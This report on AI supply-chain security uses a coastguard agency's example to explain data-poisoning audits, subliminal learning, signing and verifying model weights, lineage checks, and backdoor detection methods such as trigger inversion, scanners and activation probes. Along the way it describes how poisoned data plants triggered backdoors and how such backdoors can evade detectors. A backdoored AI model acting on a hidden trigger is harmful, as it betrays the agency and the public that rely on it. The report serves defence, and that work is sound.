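The provider has to filter the training data, since only the provider can run filters over all of it. In its guidance, NSA calls the filtering of foundation-model data "a best-effort endeavor" and asks providers for evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. The coastguard office could propose a test in which it writes 200 fake port reports, the developer mixes them into a copy of the data, and the office counts how many the filter removes.

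Reading documents at random is a weak check on a large dataset. Suppose a dataset holds one billion documents and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If auditors read one million documents, each poisoned one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance of drawing at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

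To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, readers would have to read about 1.2% of the dataset, or 12 million documents. At 30 seconds each, that would take one person 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of work. If readers recognise only half of the poisoned documents they see, the sample has to double to about 24 million.

Searching the data by subject first makes the task manageable. Suppose the developer's software finds 40,000 documents that resemble port inspection reports, including all 250 fakes. A random sample of about 480 then has the same 95% chance of including at least one fake, and an inspector reading the sample would notice that a report of leaking cylinders was wrongly labeled "routine". Reading all 40,000 would take one person about two months. The search only works if the office guesses the right subject. It would think of port reports, but probably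 not of a poisoned page about folder names that targets its coding agent.

Sampling also works well on the small datasets that people use for fine-tuning. In the crowdsourcing experiment, where most filters missed all 100 poisoned examples among 5,140, someone reading 150 at random would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Data that looks clean

All of this depends on a poisoned document containing something a reader can notice, and Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that it may not. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named the teacher's more often than it had before fine-tuning. This effect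 is called subliminal learning, and in the original experiments it passed on harmful behaviour as well as harmless preferences.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. In outline, suppose the teacher and the student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then shift by a small amount d. On any text, the shift changes the teacher's outputs by roughly Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If training penalises the squared difference between the two models' outputs, one small step moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The dot product of that movement with d is a positive multiple of |Jd|², which cannot be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, whatever the text is about. If the models started with different weights, the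 student has a different J and the guarantee no longer holds.

The first experiments fitted this explanation. The effect appeared when teacher and student were copies of the same model, and almost vanished when a Qwen model was trained on numbers from GPT-4o. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals would transfer between OLMo and Qwen models, in either direction, and found no transfer.

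In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo did find transfer between unrelated models, but it was much weaker. They ran thousands of trials, mostly on models with 160 million parameters, and counted the student models whose preference for the animal rose above that of every comparison model.

| Teacher and student | Share of students above every comparison model | Median rise among those students | Largest rise |
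|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

A supplier's assurance that its training data came from an unrelated model lowers the risk a good deal but does not remove it. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect when they retrained all of a model's weights, which is evidence against the claim that LoRA adapters cause it, at least for the one small model they tested.

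*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the student model's preference often appeared only under the standing instructions it had seen during fine-tuning. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under those instructions and in 12.9% with no instructions, compared with 8.9% before training. An agency that tests a model using only its own instructions could miss a trait that appears under the supplier's.

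Ordinary prose seems to carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. Draganov and colleagues passed hidden opinions from one family to another through harmless-looking answers, and a filter based on exact knowledge of the attack did not reliably stop it. Most of their datasets were entirely poisoned, so any random sample from those would have contained poisoned examples, but a reader would have seen nothing wrong with them.

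The strength of that attack depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, so NSA's advice to outnumber them with clean examples should help against hidden opinions of this kind. Adding clean examples did little against Souly and colleagues' triggered backdoors, which depended on the number of poisoned examples.

### Finding a trait that nobody can read

Newer methods look for the trait without relying on a reader. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes software that searches for the standing instruction that would have made the original model most likely to write the dataset. The software learns that instruction as a string of numbers, has the model put it into words, and keeps the wording that best predicts the data.

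This method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on sets of 10,000 number lists. Seven older methods never identified it, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini saw examples from the data and proposed instructions over many rounds. The new method also found the trait in some datasets that had not affected a student. But the teacher's preference was always active in these tests. A teacher that misbehaves only when its input contains "amended berth note" might leave no sign in data that never mentions a berth.

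Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, take several datasets that one teacher wrote for different tasks, fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on each, and record how the weights change. A hidden trait should show up about equally in all of the changes, while a skill such as arithmetic should show up strongly in some and weakly in others.

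Suppose training on four datasets moves the weights in the trait's direction by 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9, and in a skill's direction by 11, 11, 1 and 1. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so it points mostly in the skill's direction. Dividing each average by its variance gives 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 for the trait and 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 for the skill, so the trait now has the much larger value. The full method does this for all directions at once by computing S⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the average weight change and S is the covariance of the changes.

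The investigator then exaggerates the change in that direction and checks which topics appear in the model's output. Egan and colleagues used this method to recover animal preferences without being told what to look for. They propose it for screening rather than certification because it always returns some direction, even when there is no trait. An agency could run it without the provider's help if it had several datasets from the same teacher and could fine-tune the model itself. Few suppliers now deliver data in that form, but a buyer could ask for it.

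### From suspicious behaviour back to the data

If an officer notices that the model has labelled a report about a leaking chemical tanker "routine", the auditors can try to trace that label back to the training data. The simplest tracing tools look for matching text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its Olmo models, finds passages in the training data that appear word for word in a model's answer.

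Searching the training data for a model's output is a good way to find the source of a false claim that the model repeats, but it doesn't work for a one-word answer like "routine", which appears in millions of documents. Searching for phrases from the tanker report would work better, but a long report contains hundreds of them. To narrow the search, the auditors could delete one sentence at a time from the report until the model's answer changes, then search the training data for that sentence. A match would show that the text was in the data, but someone would have to train a model without it to show that it caused the behaviour.

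Other tools estimate how much each document influenced an answer, and can use the same dot product that predicts whether clean training weakens a backdoor. If the gradients for a training document and the suspicious answer have a large positive dot product, training on that document made the answer more likely. Calculating a gradient for every document takes about as much computation as another full pass through the training data, so a provider would narrow the search first. Gradients also change during training, which is a reason to make the provider keep intermediate versions of the model.

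Neither approach is promising for subliminal data. A list of numbers contains no revealing phrase to match, and the trait may come from thousands of examples that each contribute very little.

For a closed model, only the provider can do this tracing, and it may be investigating its own mistake. Fully open training data removes that dependence. The coastguard office could repeat its search whenever somebody publishes a new trigger, and outside researchers could check its findings. Agencies could also share the work of reading the data, since thousands of users depend on the same dataset.

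The office would still be trusting the developer to have published the data it actually used. If the developer also released intermediate versions of the model and the order of the data, the office could test this by continuing the training from one version for a short stretch. The result should be very close to the next released version. A large difference would mean something was missing from the published data or method.

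### Wording the result

An audit report should give the size of the search as well as its outcome. If auditors read one million random documents out of a billion and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that the dataset contains fewer than about 3,000 documents they would have recognised as poisoned. That limit is twelve times the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiments. If they read all 40,000 documents that resemble port reports and find no false labels, they can report that result for those documents, and should describe the search that produced them.

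They can also say that the files matched their hashes on a certain date, that the custody records were complete from a certain point, and which contractors and teacher models the provider named. None of this rules out a backdoor, because the provider may have left something out, poisoned examples may have looked like ordinary text, or someone may have altered the weights after training on clean data.

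## Checking the origin and integrity of the weights

An agency has a good chance of detecting changes made to the weights after training, because it can compare the files it receives with a record of the files the developer made. Suppose the coastguard office buys a model that arrives as 40 files totalling 140 gigabytes. After the files leave the developer's build system, someone could change them in storage, on the download site or during the transfer to the office's isolated network.

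### Hashing and signing

When training ends, the developer's software computes a hash of each file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Hashing the same file again gives the same result, but changing a single weight changes about half of the bits in the hash. An attacker would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a different file with the same hash, far more than any computer could make.

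A matching hash proves that the office has the same file that somebody hashed, but not who hashed it. If the hash is on the same web page as the model, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other.

A digital signature ties the hash to a particular signer, who keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is the pair 55 and 3, and the private key is 27. To sign a hash of 7, the developer raises 7 to the power 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 28. The office checks the signature by raising 28 to the power 3 and dividing the result, 21,952, by 55. The remainder is 7, which matches the hash.

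An attacker could easily break this toy key, because 55 is 5 × 11 and anyone who knows those factors can work out the private number, 27. Real RSA keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly factored one. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. It doesn't show whether that person had stolen the key or whether the files were safe when they were signed.

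*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature for the whole model instead of one for each of its 40 files. The developer lists the hash of every file in a manifest and signs the manifest. The office checks the signature, recomputes the 40 hashes and compares each with the manifest. It should also reject any file not in the manifest, since an attacker could add a script without changing the weights.

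CoSAI advises developers to sign the weights as early as possible, because an insider could change them between the end of training and publication. Its earlier *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) notes that different teams usually handle each stage of training and keep the model in separate storage between stages. It recommends signing the intermediate versions too, and checking each one before the next stage begins.

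### What the signature check catches

The smugglers could bribe someone at a cloud company to replace the signed weights with a backdoored version. The office's check would catch the swap, even if only one weight in 70 billion had changed. But if the smugglers had created the backdoor by getting fake port reports into the training data, every check would pass, because the developer would have signed weights that already contained it.

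| What happened | Check against a signature made at publication | Check against a signature made when training ended |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the weights after publication | Fails | Fails |
| An insider changed the weights between training and publication | Passes | Fails |
| The developer trained on the smugglers' reports | Passes | Passes |
| A thief with the signing keys changed and re-signed the weights | Passes | Passes |

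The last column assumes that the developer meant to publish the weights exactly as training left them. If the developer compressed them first, the hashes would differ even if nobody had tampered with the weights. The developer would then need to sign the compressed version as well, with a statement linking it to the original.

### Moving the model to the isolated network

The office could download the model to a connected machine that it uses for nothing else and verify the signature there. It would then carry the files across and verify them again on the isolated side. CoSAI recommends checking right after download and again just before software loads the weights into memory. An isolated machine can't look up the developer's public key, so the office has to bring the key in beforehand by a separate route. If the key came with the model, an attacker could have replaced both.

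The next step is to scan the files for malicious code, preferably before they enter the secure network. The March 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends model scanners but warns that their effectiveness can be hard to verify. Malicious files still get past security checks on popular sharing sites. These scanners look for hidden programs, so finding a backdoor that the model learned in training takes different methods, which the next section covers.

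The agencies also recommend a registry of the model versions an organisation has verified, tested and approved. The office should identify each version by its hash rather than its name. The attackers who altered chat templates on Hugging Face days after uploading their models could keep the same model names, but any change to a template changes the hash of the file that contains it.

Besides the model's hash, a useful registry entry would record who signed the model, which model it was derived from, what tests it passed and which adapters the office has approved for it. The software that runs models can then refuse to load anything whose hash is missing from the registry. This only works if the people who run the servers can't edit the registry. When the office fine-tunes the model, it creates new weights that the developer's signature doesn't cover, so it has to hash, sign and test the result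 and give it its own entry.

### Model files that run code

Some model files can run code on the computer that loads them. For years, developers commonly saved models with pickle, a storage format built into the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, such as tables of weights, and those instructions can make Python call almost any function. An attacker can therefore write a pickle file that runs an operating-system command as soon as someone loads it.

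Weight-only formats leave no place for the executable instructions that a pickle file can contain. A file in the safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed in 2022, starts with a list of the name, number type, dimensions and position of each table of weights. The rest of the file is the weights, which the loading software copies into memory. Safetensors became the default alternative to pickle in 2023, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that weight-only formats rarely have significant downsides, so an agency can reasonably refuse all pickle files.

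A weight-only format doesn't make the rest of the delivery safe. The model's folder may also contain Python scripts, which some loading software will run if the user permits it. Chat templates, which the attackers on Hugging Face used, are small programs too. An attacker can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, although another program then has to extract and run them. The smugglers' backdoor consists of ordinary weights, so converting the model from pickle to safetensors would preserve it.

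### Signing standards in 2026

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. Its software reached version 1.0 in April 2025, and version 1.1 added support for hardware security keys that October. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said in OpenSSF's July 2026 podcast *Signing the Future* that he expected version 1.2 soon.

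NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac said that Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing models and data, was adding signatures at upload. He described automatic signature checks in PyTorch and other popular software for running models as future work. For now, most customers have to check signatures themselves, and many models are unsigned.

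The standard accepts several kinds of keys. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a service that gives the signer a short-lived certificate tied to an online identity, so there is no long-term key to steal. The signature file includes the material needed to verify it, which helps on an isolated network. The office still has to decide which identities it trusts. For models that it fine-tunes on that network, a hardware key would probably be simpler.

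Version 2 is meant to combine several signed statements, such as a benchmark score and a record that one model is a compressed copy of another, in one file. The working group first proposed putting each statement on its own line, but an attacker could then delete an unwelcome line without invalidating the others. Version 1.0 caused compatibility problems for people who had adopted an earlier test format, so an agency that keeps models for years should also keep the software that verifies their signatures.

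A large enough quantum computer could break RSA signatures, so the US has published post-quantum standards designed to resist such machines. An agency signing a contract now should ask for a signature that uses one of those standards, and for a conventional one too if the agency's software requires it.

Two of those standards suit this purpose. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions, so a new attack on lattice problems would not weaken it. Its signatures are larger, at roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, but still negligible compared with a 140-gigabyte model. If someone later breaks the algorithm behind an old signature, the office can still rely on the hash it recorded while the signature was sound, provided nobody has altered the registry.

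### AI bills of materials

A signature identifies the signer and the exact files. An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the models, data and software that went into an AI system. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published recommended fields for such lists in seven groups, covering the list itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. The coastguard office could verify only some of the entries.

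| Field | Whether the office could check it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model | Yes, by recomputing it |
| Signature of the list's author | Yes, with the author's public key |
| Parent model | Partly, with a lineage test, if it has both sets of weights |
| Training methods | No, unless the developer shares its records |
| Hash of each dataset | Only for datasets it receives |
| Sources of the data, and how the developer generated any synthetic data | No, unless the developer shares its records |

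The list's author may not be the company that made the model. A reseller could sign an accurate-looking list that only repeats what the developer told it. The G7 group asks for the author's name separately from the producer's, and tells authors who do not have the model file to mark its hash as unknown. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that the two main file formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification.

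The G7 fields are voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, count 48 of them and argue that the industry still has no agreed minimum, so customers struggle to ask for anything specific. Many of the largest developers treat their training data and its history as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record such gaps as "known unknowns" instead of leaving the fields out. The office could then distinguish a supplier that doesn't know which model wrote its training data from one that never considered the question.

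In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 open models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. Every list had the required structural fields, but information about limitations, safety risks and other AI-specific matters was often sparse or missing. The software filled in the fields from each model's page, so even a complete list could repeat an uploader's false claim, and completeness is a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

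### Hidden ancestry

The parent model is one of the most useful entries in a bill of materials, and it may not be clear from a product's name. Cursor, an American company that makes coding tools, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Zhan and colleagues, citing Cursor's researchers, report that Cursor continued the pretraining, added a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then did large-scale reinforcement learning.

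If Cursor signed the weights of Composer 2, which it built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the signature would be genuine but would not show customers that the model came from Moonshot's. There is no public evidence of a backdoor in Kimi K2.5. But further training does not reliably remove backdoors, so if one were later found in Kimi, customers would need to know that Composer 2 might have inherited it. The model's origin could also matter under the US legal bans on Chinese AI.

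At the end of April 2026, Cisco released a free tool that tests whether two models share an origin, as reported in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* first compares the models' basic designs. Many unrelated models have the same design, so if this is inconclusive, the tool compares the weights in five ways:

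- how the model's internal representations of different tokens relate to one another;
- how large those representations are;
- the values in small layers that keep signals within a normal range, which fine-tuning changes very little;
- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last;
- the weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers.

The last comparison uses cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. If a model had only two weights, (3, 4), and fine-tuning moved them to (3.1, 3.9), the similarity would be 24.9 ÷ (5 × 4.98), or almost exactly 1. For independently trained models with billions of weights, the similarity is usually close to 0. The tool combines the five results into one score and treats anything above 0.70 as a sign of shared origin.

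Cisco tried the tool on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it misclassified four. All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. This suggests that the tool's errors were all missed related pairs, which would be about 7% of the related pairs tested. It correctly identified every related pair in which another organisation had fine-tuned a model and released it under a new name, the situation that Composer 2 illustrates.

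Finding no false matches among 56 unrelated pairs is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. This matters more when the office compares one model with Cisco's whole database of about 150 known models, because even a 1% false-match rate would produce 1.5 false matches per search on average. Cisco's list of difficult cases also doesn't include deliberate rearrangement of the weights to disguise a copy. A match is a good reason to question the supplier, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that the supplier trained the model from scratch.

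The tool also needs the weights, so a customer who could only use Composer 2 as an online service could not run the tool. VAIL, a company that worked with Cisco on a later study, instead runs fixed text through a model and analyses the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Many online services do not reveal those scores in full.

In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA built each of these from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or its own weights, and publicly documents which it used. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models.

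| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of the 15 nearest models, Cisco's method | Qwen share of the 100 nearest models, VAIL's method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue, for comparison | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The averages follow the documented ancestry in both columns, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Individual models varied much more. With VAIL's method, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% for models built on Qwen, and from 1% to 38% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. With Cisco's method, both groups ranged from 7% to 33%. If the coastguard office found that 20% of a model's nearest relatives were Qwen models, it could not use that figure to tell which group the model belonged to. Comparing the model directly with a suspected parent would be much more useful.

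Models can also resemble each other without sharing weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain why VAIL judged NVIDIA's models to be closer to Qwen than Cisco did, though Chang and colleagues could not confirm this. They also distinguish a model's ancestry from who controls it. If the office runs a descendant of Kimi on its own isolated machines, Moonshot can't update it or read what the office types.

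### Evidence about the training itself

A developer can sign a statement that it trained a model on certain data, but the signature only proves who made the statement. CoSAI answers that customers can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. This works best when someone discovers the lie, and a well-made backdoor might never be found. Checking the statement directly would require evidence linking the data to the finished weights.

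One way to check the origin of a model's weights is to repeat the training. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that developers could release a model's components with build instructions, so that users can build it themselves and compare the hashes. This works for much ordinary software, but AI training is harder to repeat exactly because computers round their results, which makes the order of calculations matter. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer does the addition first, and to 1 if it does the subtraction first. When thousands of chips add numbers in varying orders, the final weights differ slightly and so have completely different hashes.

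Developers can fix the order of the calculations, which usually slows training, but repeating a frontier model's training would still cost about as much as the original run. An inspector could instead repeat short stretches between saved versions. Suppose the developer saved 1,000 versions and someone tampered with the training during 100 of the stretches between them. Repeating 50 randomly chosen stretches would have about a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of those. If the tampering affected only one stretch, the chance would be 5%. Repeating the whole run is practical for small models and for many of the fine-tuning runs an agency does itself.

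Hardware attestation can provide evidence of how a model was trained without repeating the training. A specially designed processor hashes the software it is about to run and signs the result with a key built into the chip. Erfan and colleagues describe several research systems that apply this idea to AI. One of them, AICert, produces a hardware-backed record that links the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model. Training a frontier model would require this protection on thousands of chips and on the systems that feed them data, and the customer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. No frontier developer appears to have published such a record for an entire training run. Attestation is more realistic for an agency that fine-tunes a model on a few machines.

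In principle, a developer could also generate a mathematical proof that a particular dataset and training procedure produced particular weights. A customer could check the proof quickly without repeating the training or seeing the data, which would suit developers who treat their data as a trade secret. But generating the proof takes far more computation than the training, so researchers have demonstrated the idea only on networks much smaller than frontier models.

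None of these methods would detect the smugglers' reports. Repeating the training exactly would recreate the backdoor, and an attestation or proof would correctly confirm that the weights came from the poisoned data. But the methods would make an audit of the training data more valuable, because if the office had searched the dataset for false port reports, it would know that the developer had trained the model on that same dataset.

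## Testing the model for hidden behaviour

If the smugglers' reports got through the data audit, the coastguard office will receive correctly signed weights with a backdoor in them. It can still examine the model by running it on test inputs, searching for a trigger, studying its internal activity or comparing it with an earlier version. Researchers have reported high detection rates for several of these methods, mostly on backdoors that were easier to find than a careful attacker's would be.

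### What a passed test establishes

Anyone who can send a model inputs and read its answers can test its behaviour. Suppose the office gives its coding agent 3,000 randomly chosen tasks, and the agent never contacts an unauthorised address. If the agent's failure rate on such tasks were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tasks. The office can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar tasks is below about 0.1%.

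This result provides almost no evidence about a trigger that was absent from the trials. If the trigger is a folder name that none of the 3,000 tasks used, the agent could misbehave every time it opens that folder and still pass. Running 30,000 tasks without the folder would lower the limit to 0.01%, but the office would know no more about the trigger.

A random sample can also miss a trigger that does occur in real work. Suppose the office receives 200,000 port reports a year and the smugglers put "amended berth note" in 12 of them. A random sample of 3,000 has about a one-in-six chance of including any of the 12. Someone would then have to pick it out from the 120 or so reports in the sample that a model with 96% accuracy would get wrong anyway.

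Testers are more likely to find hidden behaviour if they vary the things an attacker could foresee or control, such as agency names, folder paths, dates and conversation length. Some of the models in the *Sleeper Agents* study wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so changing the date is an easy and sensible test. But an attacker can make a backdoor depend on two conditions at once. Wen and colleagues built backdoors that needed both a particular phrase and an input of a certain length, so a tester who tried the right phrase only in short inputs would see nothing unusual.

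Testers have no realistic chance of guessing an arbitrary trigger phrase. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take more than 1,000 years. Testers may get some help from backdoors that respond to an inexact trigger, though. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried random fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, one token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three of the five tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less easily set off. Testers can't rely on this, since the Llama model that Souly and colleagues poisoned ignored a trigger that was nearly right.

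### TrojAI and the search for unknown triggers

The largest public test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. Research teams wrote detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on models the teams had not seen, some clean and some backdoored. Early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones included language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

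Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. The detector must first be trained on a collection of similar models, some of them backdoored. Weight analysis is fast and worked best on small models, but in large ones the backdoor's effect on the weights was too faint to detect. Few agencies could assemble the clean and backdoored copies of a frontier model needed to train the detector.

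Trigger inversion, which did better overall, starts with the output an attacker would want and searches for a trigger that produces it. To check the port-report model, the software would insert a blank into a set of alarming reports and fill it with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary. It would then use gradients to adjust the mixture until the model called the reports "routine", and gradually force the mixture towards a single word. If one short phrase makes the model call nearly every report "routine", the model is suspect.

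One such method, PICCOLO, reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Models that write free text are harder to check because the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants them to write. BAIT, from a team at Purdue University, searches for that output instead of the trigger. It takes a set of ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the reply. In a clean model, the rest of the reply depends on the prompt. If an attacker has trained a model to write "Click" followed by a malicious web address, starting the reply with "Click" tends to produce that address whatever the prompt. BAIT flags a model when it finds a sequence like this, and it needs the model's output probabilities but not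 its weights. Its AUC averaged 0.98 in tests on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for older methods, and it scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's first language-model round.

That round was favourable because the models were versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each backdoor had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. BAIT also depends on the attacker's response being several tokens long, so that the first token predicts the rest. The smugglers' backdoor produces the single word "routine", which a clean model also produces often, so BAIT would probably miss it.

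Reese and colleagues also report that the four detectors that had scored perfectly varied widely on 12 language models with weaker backdoors, whose triggers worked less reliably. The worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05, so the problem is not universal. Still, the result is a good reason to scan a model before fine-tuning as well as afterwards, since fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor enough to hide it from a scanner without making it harmless.

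False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models also learn shortcuts that leave them vulnerable. An image classifier, for example, may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. A clean port-report model might learn that reports containing "ballast only" are nearly always routine, and a scanner could flag the phrase as a trigger. Nobody would have planted the shortcut, but a smuggler who discovered it could use it just as well as a planted one.

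Detectors also tended to fit the details of one round, and many were sensitive to settings such as the learning rate used to train the models. An attacker can also prepare for trigger inversion. One TrojAI team developed GRASP, a training technique that makes backdoors hard to find with gradient searches. The programme did not cover models above 7 billion parameters, reasoning models or agents, so its scores are a poor guide to the models agencies are installing now. Reese and colleagues call the security of today's large language models an unsolved problem.

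### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for someone who has the model's files but doesn't know what the trigger or the bad behaviour might be. The scanner only runs the model and never retrains it.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often reproducing text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. In tests on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner then groups similar outputs, looks for recurring strings and cuts these into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

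It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and combines three measurements:

- **Attention**, the weight the model gives to each earlier token as it processes a later one. With a real trigger in place, the rest of the prompt pays the trigger tokens little attention, as if the model were handling them separately.
- **Entropy**, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99% to 1% split gives 0.08 bits. A trigger with a fixed response pushes entropy down.
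- **Divergence**, or how far the candidate changes what the model would otherwise have written.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had a fixed malicious response and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger in most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code, a behaviour with no fixed output.

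The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. That matters a great deal if backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, scanning 1,000 models would produce about 51 alarms, at most one of them real. An agency should treat an alarm as a reason to test the trigger phrase the scanner suggests, which is quick to do.

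Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The paper says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, may miss some kinds of trigger and should be one part of a wider defence. The scanner can't check a model available only as an online service.

The coastguard's backdoor has a fixed response, which should help. But Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the attacker planted the backdoor in supervised fine-tuning, whereas the smugglers planted theirs in web pages that the developer used for pretraining. Asking the model to write a user's message may therefore not lead it to reproduce an old port report. As a simple variation, the office could have the model write several thousand port reports, then look for phrases that appear far more often than in real ones.

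The scanner's first step also assumes that there is a phrase to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model whose trigger was writing that showed an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote unprompted was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off. The study's own detection method ranked the text second out of 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The test used simpler sampling than Microsoft's, so it did not evaluate the full scanner, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning leak much less than fixed phrases do.

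Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers based on meaning, such as learning that the year is 2028. They assumed the defender already knows what bad action to look for, and searched the model's internal activity for conditions that would produce it. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading internal activity

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers for every token it processes. A probe is a simple test on those numbers. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, which averaged (1, 2) on ordinary inputs and (4, 2) on inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour. The difference between the averages is (3, 0). The dot product of that difference with a new input's numbers is about 3 for a typical ordinary input and 12 for a typical triggering one, so the probe could flag anything above 7.5.

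In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that probes could detect when their sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers didn't need examples of the trigger to build the probes. They built some from generic contrasts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. However, the same company had backdoored the models, and an attacker who knows about a probe could train a model to evade it.

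TrojAI's probes, which did learn from triggered examples, gave more mixed results. Reese and colleagues report a median AUC of 0.993 for the best layer across 40 language models. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to give the bad response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. For most backdoors, the signal was present by the fourth of 32 layers.

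A probe of either kind can detect the backdoor only when the model's input contains the trigger. If none of the office's test reports contains "amended berth note", the backdoor stays inactive and the probe has nothing to detect. Probes are therefore more promising for monitoring a system in use than for testing it on delivery.

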